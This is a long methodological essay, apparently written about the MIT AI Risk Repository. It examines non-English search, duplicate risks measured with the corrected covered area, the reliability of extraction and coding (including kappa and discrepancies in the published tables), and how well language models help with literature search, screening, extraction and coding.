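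Reviewers have to find a document before they can translate it. Regional databases can help, including CNKI for Chinese journals, SciELO for Spanish and Portuguese, and CiNii for Japanese. SciELO is free, but CNKI requires a subscription, and in 2023 it restricted foreign access to parts of its collection. Many Chinese frameworks appear on the websites of standards bodies and institutes, so reviewers would have to search those too. Some texts are unavailable in any language. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* translates the draft of a related standard on training data. China had issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not seen a public copy when it translated the draft.

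A native speaker should also write the search terms. The Chinese titles of the TC260 framework and the CAICT report use 安全 and contain no word for "risk", "harm" or "hazard". A literal translation of the MIT search string could miss such documents unless their abstracts mentioned risk.

Full screening in many languages takes a large team. Amano and colleagues, a group of more than 60 authors, screened papers in 16 languages and found one eligible study for every 340 papers. A review of AI risk frameworks would be narrower, but few teams could staff it in that many languages.

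A team that cannot screen every non-English record can still estimate how many eligible documents it has left out by screening a random sample. Suppose a Chinese search returns 4,000 records. A Chinese-speaking colleague reads 300 randomly chosen abstracts, which takes about two and a half hours at 30 seconds each, and finds three documents that appear eligible. The team would estimate that the full set contains 40 such documents, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 116. The interval is wide, but even its lower end would indicate a gap in the English-only collection. The team could then translate the three documents and report whether they contain any risk that its taxonomy lacks.

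## How much of the count is the same risk counted again?

Each document added to a review can repeat risks already counted as well as add new ones. The Repository's 1,725 "distinct risks" include such repeats, because Slattery and colleagues describe no step for merging equivalent entries. Health researchers have a similar problem when they review existing reviews, and they have developed a way to measure the overlap.

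### One trial, three reviews

Suppose an overview covers three reviews of the same drug, and all three include the same inconclusive trial from the earlier example, which found 2 fewer deaths per 100 among 2,000 patients. Pooling the three reports of it as though they were separate trials counts 2,000 patients as 6,000. The standard error falls from 1.28 to 0.74, and the interval now runs from 0.6 to 3.4 fewer deaths, so the drug appears to work even though no patients were added.

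*Managing overlap of primary study results across systematic reviews* (Lunny, Pieper and colleagues, 2021) treats double counting as a problem of false precision and reports finding no standard way to deal with it. Its invented example has three reviews that together cover 12 trials. The largest review is out of date and omits the four newest trials, while the best-conducted review and the most recent one each omit six. An overview that keeps only one review therefore loses at least a third of the trials, and one that keeps all three has to account for the trials that appear more than once.

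*Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews* (Bracchiglione, Meza and colleagues, 2025) examined 193 overviews of health interventions published in 2023. Of these, 85 (44%) did not mention overlap at all, and another 14 mentioned it only in the discussion.

Counting the same risk more than once in a review of AI risk frameworks inflates the review's totals and gives some authors more influence over its percentages than others. These reviews usually have no standard error for the repeats to shrink.

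### The corrected covered area

To measure overlap, reviewers draw up a table with one row for each distinct item and one column for each source, and mark every cell where a source contains an item. If there are N marks, r rows and c columns, the corrected covered area (CCA) is:

CCA = (N − r) / (rc − r)

The numerator is the number of repeats, meaning every appearance of an item after its first. The denominator is the number of repeats if every source contained every item. The result is 0% if no item appears twice and 100% if all the sources contain the same items.

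Suppose three frameworks have 45 entries between them, and a reviewer finds that these describe 20 distinct risks. That makes 25 repeats (45 − 20). If every framework listed all 20 risks, there would be 60 entries and 40 repeats (60 − 20). The corrected covered area (CCA) is therefore 25 / 40, or 62.5%.

Dawid Pieper and co-workers proposed the corrected covered area (CCA) in 2014, as *Effectiveness of lasers in managing dentine hypersensitivity* notes. On their scale, overlap is slight up to 5%, moderate from 6% to 10%, high from 11% to 15%, and very high above that. *Operative Versus Non-Operative Management for Pancreatic Trauma*, a recent medical example, covers six reviews that cite 95 different studies a total of 137 times, for a CCA of 8.8%. Overlap is moderate overall, but some of the reviews are near-duplicates, with one containing 20 of the 24 studies in another and 16 of the 17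 in a third.

Bracchiglione and colleagues, including Pieper, call the thresholds arbitrary. They recalculated the CCA for seven overviews under 16 sets of assumptions, and in one case it rose from 5.2% to 18.7%. The assumptions included whether to count several papers about one study as a single item, and whether to ignore cells that had to be empty because the study appeared after the review.

Reviewers of AI risk would struggle to make that last adjustment because an author in 2016 could have imagined a risk that became familiar only later, whereas a reviewer in 2016 could not have included a trial from 2020.

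### How one risk becomes several entries

Repeats are easiest to find when a team has published more than once. The three papers by Weidinger and co-workers, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, are the clearest case. In their coding notes, Slattery and colleagues describe risks in these papers as "near-identical". At least five other teams have two documents each in the collection.

The table compares pairs of documents using the published coding against the 24 subdomains. For each pair, the CCA is the number of subdomains that both documents cover divided by the number that at least one covers.

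| Documents | Subdomains in each | In both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger, 2022 and 2023 | 13 and 15 | 13 | 87% |
| International AI Safety Report, 2024 interim and 2025 full versions | 11 and 11 | 10 | 83% |
| Deng, 2023, and Sun, 2023 (the same five authors) | 5 and 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Wirtz, 2020 and 2022 | 7 and 14 | 7 | 50% |
| MLCommons safety benchmark, versions 0.5 and 1.0 | 6 and 6 | 4 | 50% |
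| Hendrycks, 2022 and 2023 | 6 and 6 | 3 | 33% |
| Two documents picked at random | about 8 each | 3 or 4 | about 26% |

Two documents can share a subdomain without sharing any categories, so a high overlap figure is a reason to compare them closely rather than proof of repetition. The two Hendrycks papers overlap little more than a random pair, which suggests that a shared first author is not enough reason to treat two documents as one.

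Reviews also introduce repeats. The Repository includes 27 narrative and systematic reviews, which collect what others have written. Before writing their search strings, for example, Uuk and co-workers consulted five papers that are also in the Repository. If two frameworks list a risk and a review drawing on both repeats it, the database gains three entries from two original judgements.

Other authors borrow categories without calling their work a review. This is hard to detect because a heading like "misinformation" needs no citation. Researchers also carry ideas from one paper to another. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for example, is an author of Weidinger's 2021 and 2022 papers and of Uuk's taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues do not trace which documents borrowed from which, so the extent of borrowing is unknown.

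The Repository team could eventually count its own categories as new evidence. It hopes to reduce duplication among future frameworks, which presumably means more people would reuse its taxonomy. If the team then added their frameworks to the database, the taxonomy would seem to gain independent support. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, already link an auditing company's categories to 18 other frameworks, including the Repository. They say their categories come from experience auditing AI systems, so the links are not evidence of copying, but a reviewer who added their taxonomy to the database would have to consider whether any categories were copied.

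### How much overlap does the Repository have?

A quick estimate uses the average of 8 subdomains per document. With 74 documents, that gives 592 marks in a table of 24 rows, so the CCA is (592 − 24) / (24 × 74 − 24), or about 32%. The published coding has 607 marks for the 72 documents with codable risks, which gives a CCA of 34%. Both figures are more than twice Pieper's threshold for very high overlap.

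However, the comparison with Pieper's threshold means little. When there are many sources, the CCA is close to the average share of items that each source contains. The average document covers 8.4 of the 24 subdomains, or 35%, so the CCA of 34% adds almost nothing to that average.

The result also depends on how broadly the reviewer defines an item.

| What counts as one item | Number of items | CCA |
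|---|---|---|
| An entry, as copied from its source | 1,725 | 0% |
| A subdomain | 24 | 34% |
| A domain | 7 | about 66% |

The first row is based on the literal meaning of "distinct", under which every entry is a different risk and there are no repeats. The other rows group quite different problems as the same risk. For instance, "Lack of capability or robustness" covers both a medical system that cannot weigh ethical principles and a model that fails on unusual data. The number of different risks in the database must be between 24 and 1,725, but nobody has published an estimate.

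The team could estimate the number of different risks from a sample. For each of 100 randomly chosen entries, someone would search the database for every other entry that describes the same risk. An entry with no match would score 1, an entry in a group of two 1/2, and an entry in a group of five 1/5. Suppose that 40 entries have no match, 30 are in groups of two and 30 are in groups of five. The average score is then 0.61 (40 + 15 + 6, divided by 100). Multiplying this by the 1,725 entries in the database gives an estimate of about 1,050 different risks. The estimate would depend on how strictly the team defined a match, so two people should judge the matches separately.

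### Agreement or copying?

Overlap between subdomains shows that authors write about the same subjects, but not why. Bracchiglione and colleagues point out that overlap between medical reviews can be legitimate replication, and that confidence may increase when reviewers using different methods reach the same conclusion. Similarly, if a computer scientist and a labour lawyer each conclude from their own work that AI will worsen employment conditions, a reader has two judgements to consider. If the lawyer took the heading from the computer scientist, there may be only one, but a table of subdomains would look the same.

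Authors who cite an earlier framework, use its wording and repeat its examples have probably borrowed from it. Authors in another field who describe the same risk in their own terms, with different examples, are more likely to have identified it independently.

A paper that borrows a risk category can still add new evidence. Even if MITRE had taken every heading from Weidinger for its study of real chatbot incidents, the incidents would still be worth counting. A reviewer who discards a repeated risk category may lose the observations attached to it, whereas a medical reviewer who finds the same trial twice can discard one copy without losing any patient data.

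### Why did the share of risks attributed to AI fall?

Between the first and current versions of the Repository, the share of entries that coders classed as caused by AI fell by nine percentage points. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use these shares to design interventions, with training requirements for risks caused by human decisions and technical standards for those caused by AI systems. It therefore matters whether the drop reflects the literature or how the team built the database.

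| Cause | First version, 777 entries | Current version, 1,725 entries | Share of the 948 new entries, if nobody changed the old codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51% | 42% | about 35% |
| Human | 34% | 38% | about 41% |
| Other or unclear | 15% | 20% | about 24% |

The last column shows how different the new documents would have to be from the old ones to explain the whole change. They could be that different, since they include several government reports and a study of how people misuse generative AI. But coders may also have become more willing to choose "human" or "other". If the new entries were like the old ones, the fall would be explained by coders applying the "AI" code more strictly to about 155 entries.

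Changes in the mix of subjects explain very little of the nine-point change in the AI share. The mix affects the total because coders attribute 81% of entries on fraud and scams to humans but 87% of entries on false information to AI. Applying the current rate for each subdomain to the 2024 mix gives an AI share of about 46%, and applying the same rates to the current mix gives about 45%, so the shift in subjects accounts for roughly one of the nine points. Most of the remaining change must have happened within subjects, either because the new documents described the same problems differently or because the coders read them differently.

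Repeated papers may also have contributed. Weidinger's 2022 paper has six areas and 20 subcategories, which would make 26 entries. If her other two papers each supplied about as many, the three made up 10% of the first version but less than 5% of the current one. Their pattern of causes would then have influenced the 2024 percentages about twice as much as the current ones.

Anyone can partly check this by selecting the 43 original documents in the public database and counting their current codes. If AI still accounts for 51% of their entries, the team probably did not revise the old coding. That result would not show whether the new documents were different or the coders had changed their standards by the time they read them.

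To settle that question, the same people would have to recode old and new entries together without knowing which were which. Suppose they recoded 200 of each, with titles and dates removed. If differences between the documents explain the whole change, coders should attribute about 51% of the old entries and 35% of the new ones to AI, a gap of 16 points. If changed coding explains it all, there should be no gap. With these samples, the margin of error on the gap would be about 10 points either way, which is small enough to distinguish between these two extremes but too large to measure precisely how much each factor contributed.

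### Ways to remove duplicates

The most direct remedy is to merge equivalent entries, but reviewers need a rule for what counts as equivalent. Galdon Clavell and colleagues merge two risks if an auditor would always test them together and split a risk if it needs two different tests, which gives them 70 current subcategories. This rule suits auditors, but a regulator deciding who is liable for a privacy breach might need to separate risks that an auditor would test together.

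Their comparison of frameworks shows how much the total number of risks depends on the rule for merging them. They link each of their risks to similar ones elsewhere and grade each link, for example as exact, close, broad or narrow. Leakage of personal data has links to seven frameworks, three of which are documents in the Repository. IBM's AI Risk Atlas and a 2024 classification of government and company policies each contain an exact match, and a US government profile of generative AI contains a close one. Merging only exact matches would reduce these three matching risks to two, and merging close matches as well would reduce them to one.

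The company's auditors found no exact match for unequal outcomes across protected groups in any of the three frameworks, only two close matches and a broader category. A reviewer who merged only exact matches would therefore merge none of these. A reviewer who also merged close matches could combine risks that differ too much, because two risks that each closely match a third may not closely match each other. The auditors made the links by hand and expect to revise them as the frameworks change.

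A simpler method is to keep only the latest document from each of the six teams in the earlier table. The MIT team would then drop seven documents and have 65 left with codable risks. By the published coding, the share of documents covering security attacks would change most, rising from 35% to 38%. The share covering harm to the value of human creative work would fall from 32% to 29%, and the share covering AI pursuing its own goals would rise from 49% to 51%. Successive papers by these teams therefore have little effect on the percentages of documents, although they could have a larger effect on the percentages of entries.

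The rule can also discard content. According to the team's coding, the interim International AI Safety Report covers overreliance on AI but the full version does not. Reviewers could avoid this by keeping every document and giving each team a total weight of one, so that each of Weidinger's three papers counts as a third of a document. They would still have to define a team, which is difficult when researchers like Kasirzadeh work with several groups.

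Tracing citations could reveal borrowing that the other methods miss. For each subdomain a document covers, a reviewer would check whether it credits an earlier framework and, if so, count only the original source. At ten minutes for each of the 607 marks in the coding table, this would take about 100 hours. The results would still be imperfect, because a citation may acknowledge related work that the authors did not use, and authors can pick up an idea without citing anyone.

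Counting documents instead of entries means that each document counts at most once per subdomain, however many subcategories it has. For example, inequality and poorer jobs make up only slightly more of the entries than multi-agent risks do, but they appear in about six times as many documents. The percentage of documents is the better measure of how widely authors recognize a risk. But it gives a single sentence the same weight as a detailed analysis, and it still counts Weidinger's three papers separately.

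Reviewers can also report their results with and without the 27 reviews, to show how far the percentages depend on documents that collect other people's categories. Broad reviews cover many subdomains (Uuk's covers 18), so dropping them would lower the percentages even if they had repeated nothing. Whether the order of the subdomains changes would therefore be more informative than how far the percentages fall. Excluding reviews altogether would be a mistake, because the Repository would lose AI welfare, which is covered by only two documents, both of them reviews.

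### The case for keeping duplicates

Slattery's team had a good reason to leave duplicates in the database, because they preserve each source's wording. A user can compare how different authors understand privacy by reading their descriptions side by side. To merge the entries, reviewers would have to write a new description or choose one author's version, and either could hide a disagreement. If they later found they had merged two different risks, they would need the original entries to separate them again.

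The best solution is to keep every entry and link those that match. The Repository's team could add a column that groups equivalent entries and grades each match, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues do, and two more that record who wrote each document and any earlier framework they credit for the category. Users could then count entries, distinct risks or independent teams, depending on their question. Someone using the Repository as a checklist would probably want each risk listed once, while a researcher studying how authors describe a risk would want every version.

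## Would another team extract and code the same risks?

Every count in the Repository depends on how its team copied risks out of documents and assigned them to categories. A second team with the same 74 documents might produce 1,200 entries or 2,500, and its percentages might differ too. Nobody has tried repeating the work with a second team, so the evidence has to come from the original team's description of its work, medical research on extraction errors, and checks on the published tables.

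### Four decisions behind each entry

To add a risk to the database, someone has to decide which passages describe a risk, where one risk ends and the next begins, how to word the entry, and which category it belongs in. Two careful people can disagree about any of these.

Uuk's taxonomy of systemic risks shows why the first decision is difficult. It has 13 categories and 50 sources of risk, so an extractor could record 13 entries or 63, depending on whether they count the sources.

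Assigning categories can be just as difficult. When a model discriminates because of incomplete training data, a coder could reasonably choose either humans or AI as the cause, since Slattery and colleagues mention both people "choosing poor training data" and AI systems "inadvertently developing biases". Deception appears in their descriptions of both dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals, so an entry about a deceptive model could go in either subdomain.

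### One paragraph, one entry or six

Where extractors draw the line between one risk and the next most directly affects the total number of risks. Slattery's team quotes a passage on misinformation from Weidinger's 2022 paper that it used to decide whether an entry belonged under false or misleading information. An extractor who follows the paper's headings would count the passage as one risk, while someone who records each harm separately could count six.

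| Harm described in the passage | Closest MIT subdomain |
|---|---|
| A person forms a false belief, which threatens their autonomy | False or misleading information |
| A person suffers material harm | False or misleading information |
| False beliefs lead to further AI safety risks | No clear match |
| People become more confident in unfounded opinions, which increases polarization | Polluted information ecosystem |
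| Distrust grows and society loses a shared basis for knowledge | Polluted information ecosystem |
| A model presents a majority opinion as fact and marginalizes minority views | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |

Both extractions are defensible. Following the headings respects the authors' own structure, while listing the harms preserves details that a single heading hides.

The choice also affects which subjects a document seems to cover. In the published coding, Weidinger's 2022 paper does not cover pollution of the information ecosystem. The finer extraction would add that subdomain, raising the number of documents that cover it from 12 to 13. Counting documents instead of entries therefore reduces the extractor's influence but doesn't remove it.

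Extractors also need a rule for headings that contain subheadings. The MIT team counts both, which gives 26 entries for Weidinger's 2022 paper, while counting only the subheadings would give 20. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but neither helps much with a report that discusses its risks in continuous prose.

### What the MIT team did

Five authors extracted the risks for the first version. They designed a spreadsheet with columns for the page number and for the name and description of each category and subcategory. They revised it over several rounds of pilot testing and compared their work on randomly selected documents. Each person then extracted risks alone, and the group met regularly to discuss problems and settle conflicts.

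Three authors did the coding, with one person coding each entry and discussing it with the team where necessary. For the domain taxonomy, a single author coded all 777 entries in the first version. That probably made the codes more consistent with one another, but any unusual reading of a definition would affect the whole database, and there is no second set of codes to reveal it.

The team copied the original authors' wording to avoid adding its own interpretation, and the page numbers let readers check each entry against its source. Another team following the same rule would word an entry in largely the same way, but it could choose different passages to copy or divide them in different places.

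Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that extracting in duplicate would have reduced errors and that nobody outside the team has tested whether coders can apply the taxonomies consistently.

### What does 91% agreement mean?

The team reported agreement figures only for screening, not for extraction or coding. Two people agreed on 21 of 23 titles and abstracts (91%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 98%) and on all of about nine full texts (95% confidence interval of about 70% to 100%).

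Even as a measure of screening, 91% is hard to interpret, because two people who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when people agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

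Suppose the two screeners both included 10 records, both excluded 11, and each included one that the other rejected. They then agreed on 21 of the 23 records (91%), and each included 11 and excluded 12. If they had chosen independently at those rates, they would both have included a record 23% of the time (11/23 × 11/23) and both excluded it 27% of the time (12/23 × 12/23). Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.91 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.83.

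The same 21 agreements can give very different results.

| Both included | Both excluded | Disagreed | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 2 | 50% | 0.83 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 84% | 0.45 |
| 0 | 21 | 2 | 92% | −0.05 |

The article does not report how many records each person included, but the last row is probably closest. Only 1.1% of the records the team read went on to full-text assessment. At that rate, a random sample of 23 would contain no such record about three times in four. The 91% agreement may therefore mostly reflect that both people could recognize an irrelevant paper.

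A kappa near zero would not prove that the screeners were careless either. One more record that both people included would have raised it from −0.05 to 0.45. The sample had too few relevant records to measure how well two people agree on which records to include. The team could have calibrated on a set with more records that were likely to be relevant, and it could still publish the four counts behind the 91%.

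### How often do medical reviewers make mistakes?

Medical researchers have studied extraction more closely, mainly for numerical results. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found six studies. In one, researchers re-extracted data from two trials in each of 27 meta-analyses and found an error in at least one of those trials for 63% of the meta-analyses. In another, a statistician found errors in half of the reviews checked, but none of the errors changed a review's conclusions.

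The usual safeguard is double extraction, in which two people independently extract data from the same document and then resolve their differences. A 2006 study by Buscemi and colleagues compared this with single extraction on 30 trials. According to Mathes and colleagues, single extraction produced 21.7% more errors and double extraction took 49 minutes longer on average, but the pooled results hardly differed.

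*Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, a pilot report by Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues, defines single extraction as extraction by one person with verification by another. The MIT article describes regular meetings but doesn't mention a second person checking every entry. The pilot report therefore probably understates how much the MIT team could have gained from double extraction.

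The reporting of the 21.7% shows how easily errors enter a review. Mathes and colleagues had one person extract their data and a second verify them, yet they call the figure a relative difference under their table and a risk difference in their text. If double extraction led to errors in 20% of items, single extraction would lead to errors in about 24% if the figure is a relative difference, or about 42% if it is a risk difference in percentage points.

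Experience seems to do little to prevent errors. In one of the six studies, people with minimal, moderate and substantial experience all made errors in roughly a quarter of items. But *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, the protocol for a trial of extraction software, mentions pilot data in which less experienced people made more errors.

Double extraction doesn't remove every error. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) reports a randomized trial with 100 postgraduate students, whose main finding is in the title. Training may help too, although Mathes's team found no study that tested it. The nearest evidence comes from research using patients' medical records. *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* describes a project with formal training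 and continuous checks, in which 1.0% to 2.6% of fields contained errors. That was 4 to 5.5 percentage points below the rate in earlier studies, but the project may have differed from them in other ways.

### Mistakes and defensible choices

Some disagreements between extractors involve no mistake. Carroll, Scope and Kaltenthaler (2013), in *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, compared three reviews of the same hip operations. For each of three outcomes, they looked at up to 24 numbers from trials that all three reviews included, and used their own review as the reference.

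Clear errors accounted for differences in 8% to 17% of the numbers, depending on the outcome and the review. Choices between alternatives in the trial reports accounted for differences in 8% to 42%. For example, one trial reported some repeat operations that surgeons had planned but not yet performed. Two of the reviews included these operations and the third did not. Two of the three review teams rarely explained such choices, perhaps because each choice had seemed obvious to the person making it.

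The six-way split of Weidinger's paragraph is a difference of this kind. A second person who only verifies entries would catch a misquotation or a wrong page number, but would probably accept how the first person divided the text into risks. Two people who extract independently are much more likely to notice that they divided it differently.

Disagreement is probably more common in AI risk reviews than in the hip reviews, because nearly everything the team extracts in an AI risk review is text. Carroll and colleagues chose simple counts of events, and they cite earlier findings that long pieces of text cause more errors than simple items.

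The hip reviews still reached similar results. Their estimates of the relative risk of death within a year were 0.80, 0.85 and 0.87, which did not differ significantly. The Repository's percentages could be equally stable if coders' disagreements cancel out, but they will not cancel out if one person consistently divides risks more finely than the others or more readily attributes them to humans. Each MIT extractor worked alone, so a document may have many entries partly because of who read it. If the team recorded who extracted each document, it could compare the extractors' average numbers of entries per page.

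### What readers can check with open data

The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes the database through Google Sheets and OneDrive, and the article's supplement shows which categories each document covers. Readers can use these to recalculate the published figures, several of which do not match the recalculated values.

| Published figure | Recalculation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 65 of 74 documents (85%) discuss risks caused by humans | 65 of 74 is 88%. The coding table marks 63 documents, which is 85% | The percentage is right and the count is wrong |
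| 1,725 entries in total | 1,480 coded by cause, 136 with too little information and 87 that are not risks make 1,703 | Unknown for the other 22 |
| 52% of documents cover human-computer interaction | The subdomain table marks 38 documents, which is 52% of 73. The collection has 74, of which 72 have codable risks | Wrong total |
| "A majority" of risks have AI as their cause (42%) | 42% is not a majority | The sentence dates from the first version, when the figure was 51% |
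| Causes of risks from competitive dynamics | The percentages in one table imply 20 entries, and those in another imply 21 | One table omits an entry |

The first problem affects all nine categories of the causal taxonomy. In each, the printed count is one or two higher than the number of documents marked in the table, but the percentage matches the table.

Old figures also remain on the project's website. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's announcement of the December 2025 version describes a database of over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, although that update raised the number of frameworks from 65 to 74.

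These discrepancies are small and do not affect the article's main conclusions. Most seem to have arisen when the team updated its text and tables, rather than when it read the documents. The 22 missing entries are the exception, because they could be entries that nobody coded. Filtering the public spreadsheet for rows with no causal code and no stated reason for omitting it would help find them. The same spreadsheet would show whether there are 20 or 21 entries on competitive dynamics.

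Open data are less useful for finding omissions. A reader can check an entry's wording against the cited page and dispute its code, but a risk that the extractor overlooked has no entry, so the reader has to go back to the original document to find it.

### A replication study

Researchers would need to test extraction and coding separately to find out whether another team would get the same results. If the other team did both, differences between the two teams' extracted entries would make it impossible to compare their codes one by one.

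For the coding test, two people from outside the project would independently code 400 entries, using only the published definitions. They should come from different fields, such as law and computer science, and should not see the existing codes or the names of the documents. The sample would contain 15 entries from each of 23 subdomains, the three entries that probably make up the AI welfare subdomain, and 52 entries that the MIT team left uncoded. A simple random sample would include too few entries from rare subdomains. At two minutes per entry, each person would need about 13 hours.

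The researchers would calculate kappa for each causal category and for the subdomains, weighting the results to match the proportions in the full database. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which matters more when there are few options. For entity, which has three options, the published percentages imply chance agreement of about 36%, so 80% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.69. For the 24 subdomains, chance agreement is about 5%, so the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.79. With this sample, the margin of error for entity would be about 0.07, or somewhat more because entries from the same document resemble each other.

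The two outsiders' codes would also help explain any disagreement. If they agree with each other but not with the published codes, the MIT coders probably followed rules they never wrote down. If the outsiders disagree with each other, the definitions are too open to interpretation, and the team should rewrite them or merge the categories people confuse.

For the extraction test, two other outsiders would each extract risks from the same 15 documents, about a fifth of the collection, using the MIT template and instructions. Five documents should have nested headings, five a simple list or table, and five continuous prose. Other people would then match the two sets of entries to each other and to the published entries.

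Kappa does not work for extraction, because nobody can count the passages that both people correctly left out. The researchers could instead divide twice the number of matches by the total number of entries in the two sets. If one person extracts 30 entries, the other extracts 24, and 20 of them match, agreement is 40 / 54, or 74%. They should separately record cases where one person's single entry corresponds to several of the other's, since a clearer rule about boundaries could fix those.

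They should decide what counts as failure before they start. For coding, a reasonable threshold would be a kappa below 0.6, either between the outsiders or between one of them and the published codes, though that figure is only a common rule of thumb. Extraction would fail if agreement was below 70%, or if using an outsider's entries changed a document's coverage by more than two subdomains on average. The average document covers only eight, so a change that large would make the coverage of individual documents unreliable.

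Some claims need more agreement than these thresholds require. AI was coded as the cause in 42% of the 1,480 entries and humans in 38%. Recoding about 30 entries from AI to humans would make these shares equal, so even a kappa of 0.8 could not establish which cause is more common. The 81% majority for human causes of fraud and scams would remain a majority even with a good deal of disagreement between coders.

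The MIT team could start on a smaller scale with its next update. The last update added nine documents. If a second person independently extracted and coded a batch of that size, the project would have its first agreement figures for either step.

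## Can language models do the searching, extraction and coding?

A language model could serve as the second extractor or coder that the Repository lacks, at far lower cost than another person. Researchers from the same group have tried models on a closely related task.

### The mitigation scan and its successor

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected actions that reduce AI risks, such as testing models before release or protecting staff who report safety problems. They extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents and sorted 815 into 23 subcategories. They used language models to pick out likely mitigations and suggest a category for each, and compared the models' extractions with an author's extractions from the same documents.

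The models sometimes invented mitigations, merged separate ones or left some out, so the authors extracted the mitigations themselves. The models were more useful for suggesting categories, because an author reviewed every suggestion and could change it.

Some of these failures are easier to catch than others. If a model has to quote its source, a simple program can find invented entries by searching the document for each quotation. A person who compares an entry with the passage it quotes will often notice if it merges two mitigations. But finding an omission requires reading the whole document, which uses up most of the time the model saved. The team did not name the models or report how often each failure occurred, so its results are a poor guide to how a newer model would perform.

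By November 2026 the group had published a larger collection, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*. The team screened over 12,000 records, asked 104 experts for further documents, and extracted 2,206 mitigations from 47 frameworks. This time it used "LLM-assisted coding" to classify the mitigations and checked the results against human reviewers. The project's web page mentions language models only for coding.

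The amount of coding helps explain the change. Each mitigation needs six labels: what it aims to achieve, how it works, who carries it out, when, which risk it addresses, and which stage of risk management it supports. That makes over 13,000 labels. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 110 hours to assign them once.

### Finding a passage is easier than labelling it

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to study what British listed companies write about AI. It processed 9,821 annual reports in three steps. A keyword filter selected 24,189 passages that contained terms such as "machine learning". Google's Gemini 3 Flash then labelled each passage by type, for example as describing a risk or the company's own use of AI. Finally, the model assigned each risk to one or more of ten categories.

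The researchers compared the model's labels with a person's on 474 passages. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Type of passage | Passages of this type | Recall | Precision | Passages the model wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company uses AI | 147 | 97% | 57% | about 110 |
| AI risk | 101 | 97% | 82% | about 20 |
| Named AI supplier | 33 | 91% | 67% | about 15 |
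| Harm that AI has already caused | 0 | – | 0% | 40 |

The model found nearly every relevant passage but also labelled many that did not qualify. The researchers measured agreement between the person's and the model's full sets of labels by dividing the number of labels both had used by the number at least one of them had used. Agreement averaged 0.73 for the type of passage but only 0.33 for the ten risk categories.

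Suppose a company warns that criminals could use a cloned voice to trick its staff into making a payment. Almost any reader would recognize this as an AI risk. But a person might label it only "cybersecurity", while the model labels it "cybersecurity", "operational" and "information integrity". They share one label out of three, for a score of 0.33, though neither has made an obvious mistake. A reader needs only one good reason to consider the passage relevant, but two readers will label it identically only if they agree on whether each category applies.

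The recall figures are somewhat inflated. All 474 passages had already passed the keyword filter, so a report that used only the term "intelligent systems" could not count as a miss. The researchers also used just one annotator and resolved disagreements after seeing the model's output, which may have moved the reference labels towards the model's.

The model wrongly applied the harm label to 40 of the 474 test passages, yet the final results contain only nine harm labels in the entire collection. The tested version of the system therefore probably differed from the one that produced the final results.

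*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by the MIT group, shows how far people agree with one another on similar material. The study used GPT-5.2 to code 539 documents from 200 large companies against the Repository's 24 subdomains. Kappa for whether a risk was present ranged from 0.64 to 0.88. For which risk was present, overlap ranged from 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a person, and from 0.48 to 0.64 between two people.

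The model therefore agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the categories. The figures are also rare evidence of how consistently people apply the Repository's domain taxonomy. Agreement might be higher on the Repository's own entries, because an author's risk category is usually more explicit than a remark in an annual report. People reviewed the result for each of the 4,800 combinations of company and risk.

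### Searching

In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Kudelka (2026) compared four widely available AI search tools with a librarian's baseline built from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. She tested plain-language requests and Boolean search strings in 16 runs, keeping at most 20 results from each. The plain-language requests often produced too few records, faulty citation details and little overlap with the baseline. Boolean strings produced more records that she could verify, but the results still changed between runs.

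Verifying each record in a review does not make its search repeatable. Suppose a tool returns 20 genuine, relevant papers on Monday and 20 on Tuesday for the same query, with eight in common. A reader who checks every reference will find no errors, but each list lacks 12 papers that are in the other. The audit tested short searches of the kind students make, so it does not show how the tools would perform in an exhaustive search.

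Language models can still help reviewers write a conventional search string. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, describes a model trained on 10,346 search queries from registered reviews. The model's searches had a median recall of 85% but retrieved many irrelevant records, and librarians judged them useful only as starting points. *ARISMA* recommends that reviewers list some papers the search must find, ask a model for synonyms, edit the string, and have someone else check it. If the string then misses any of the listed papers, *ARISMA* recommends fixing it and testing it again.

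This procedure would have suited the MIT search, whose string omitted "classification", "typology" and "machine learning". A model could have suggested these terms in seconds. Once the reviewers settle on a string, the search is as repeatable as any other, however they came up with the terms.

### Tests of screening and extraction

Most published tests of screening and extraction come from health or public policy. The table gives results that Moghaddam and Alipour report, plus two from *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026).

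| Task | Model or system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for a review of opioid policies | GPT-4 | Recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 articles, with an estimated false-exclusion rate of 0% (upper confidence bound 5%) |
| Screening for a review with regular updates | GPT-4o | Kept every study that the reviewers finally included, and cut the simulated workload by 65–85% |
| Screening in three reviews | 18 language models | Cut one reviewer's workload by 33–93%, depending strongly on the wording of the criteria |
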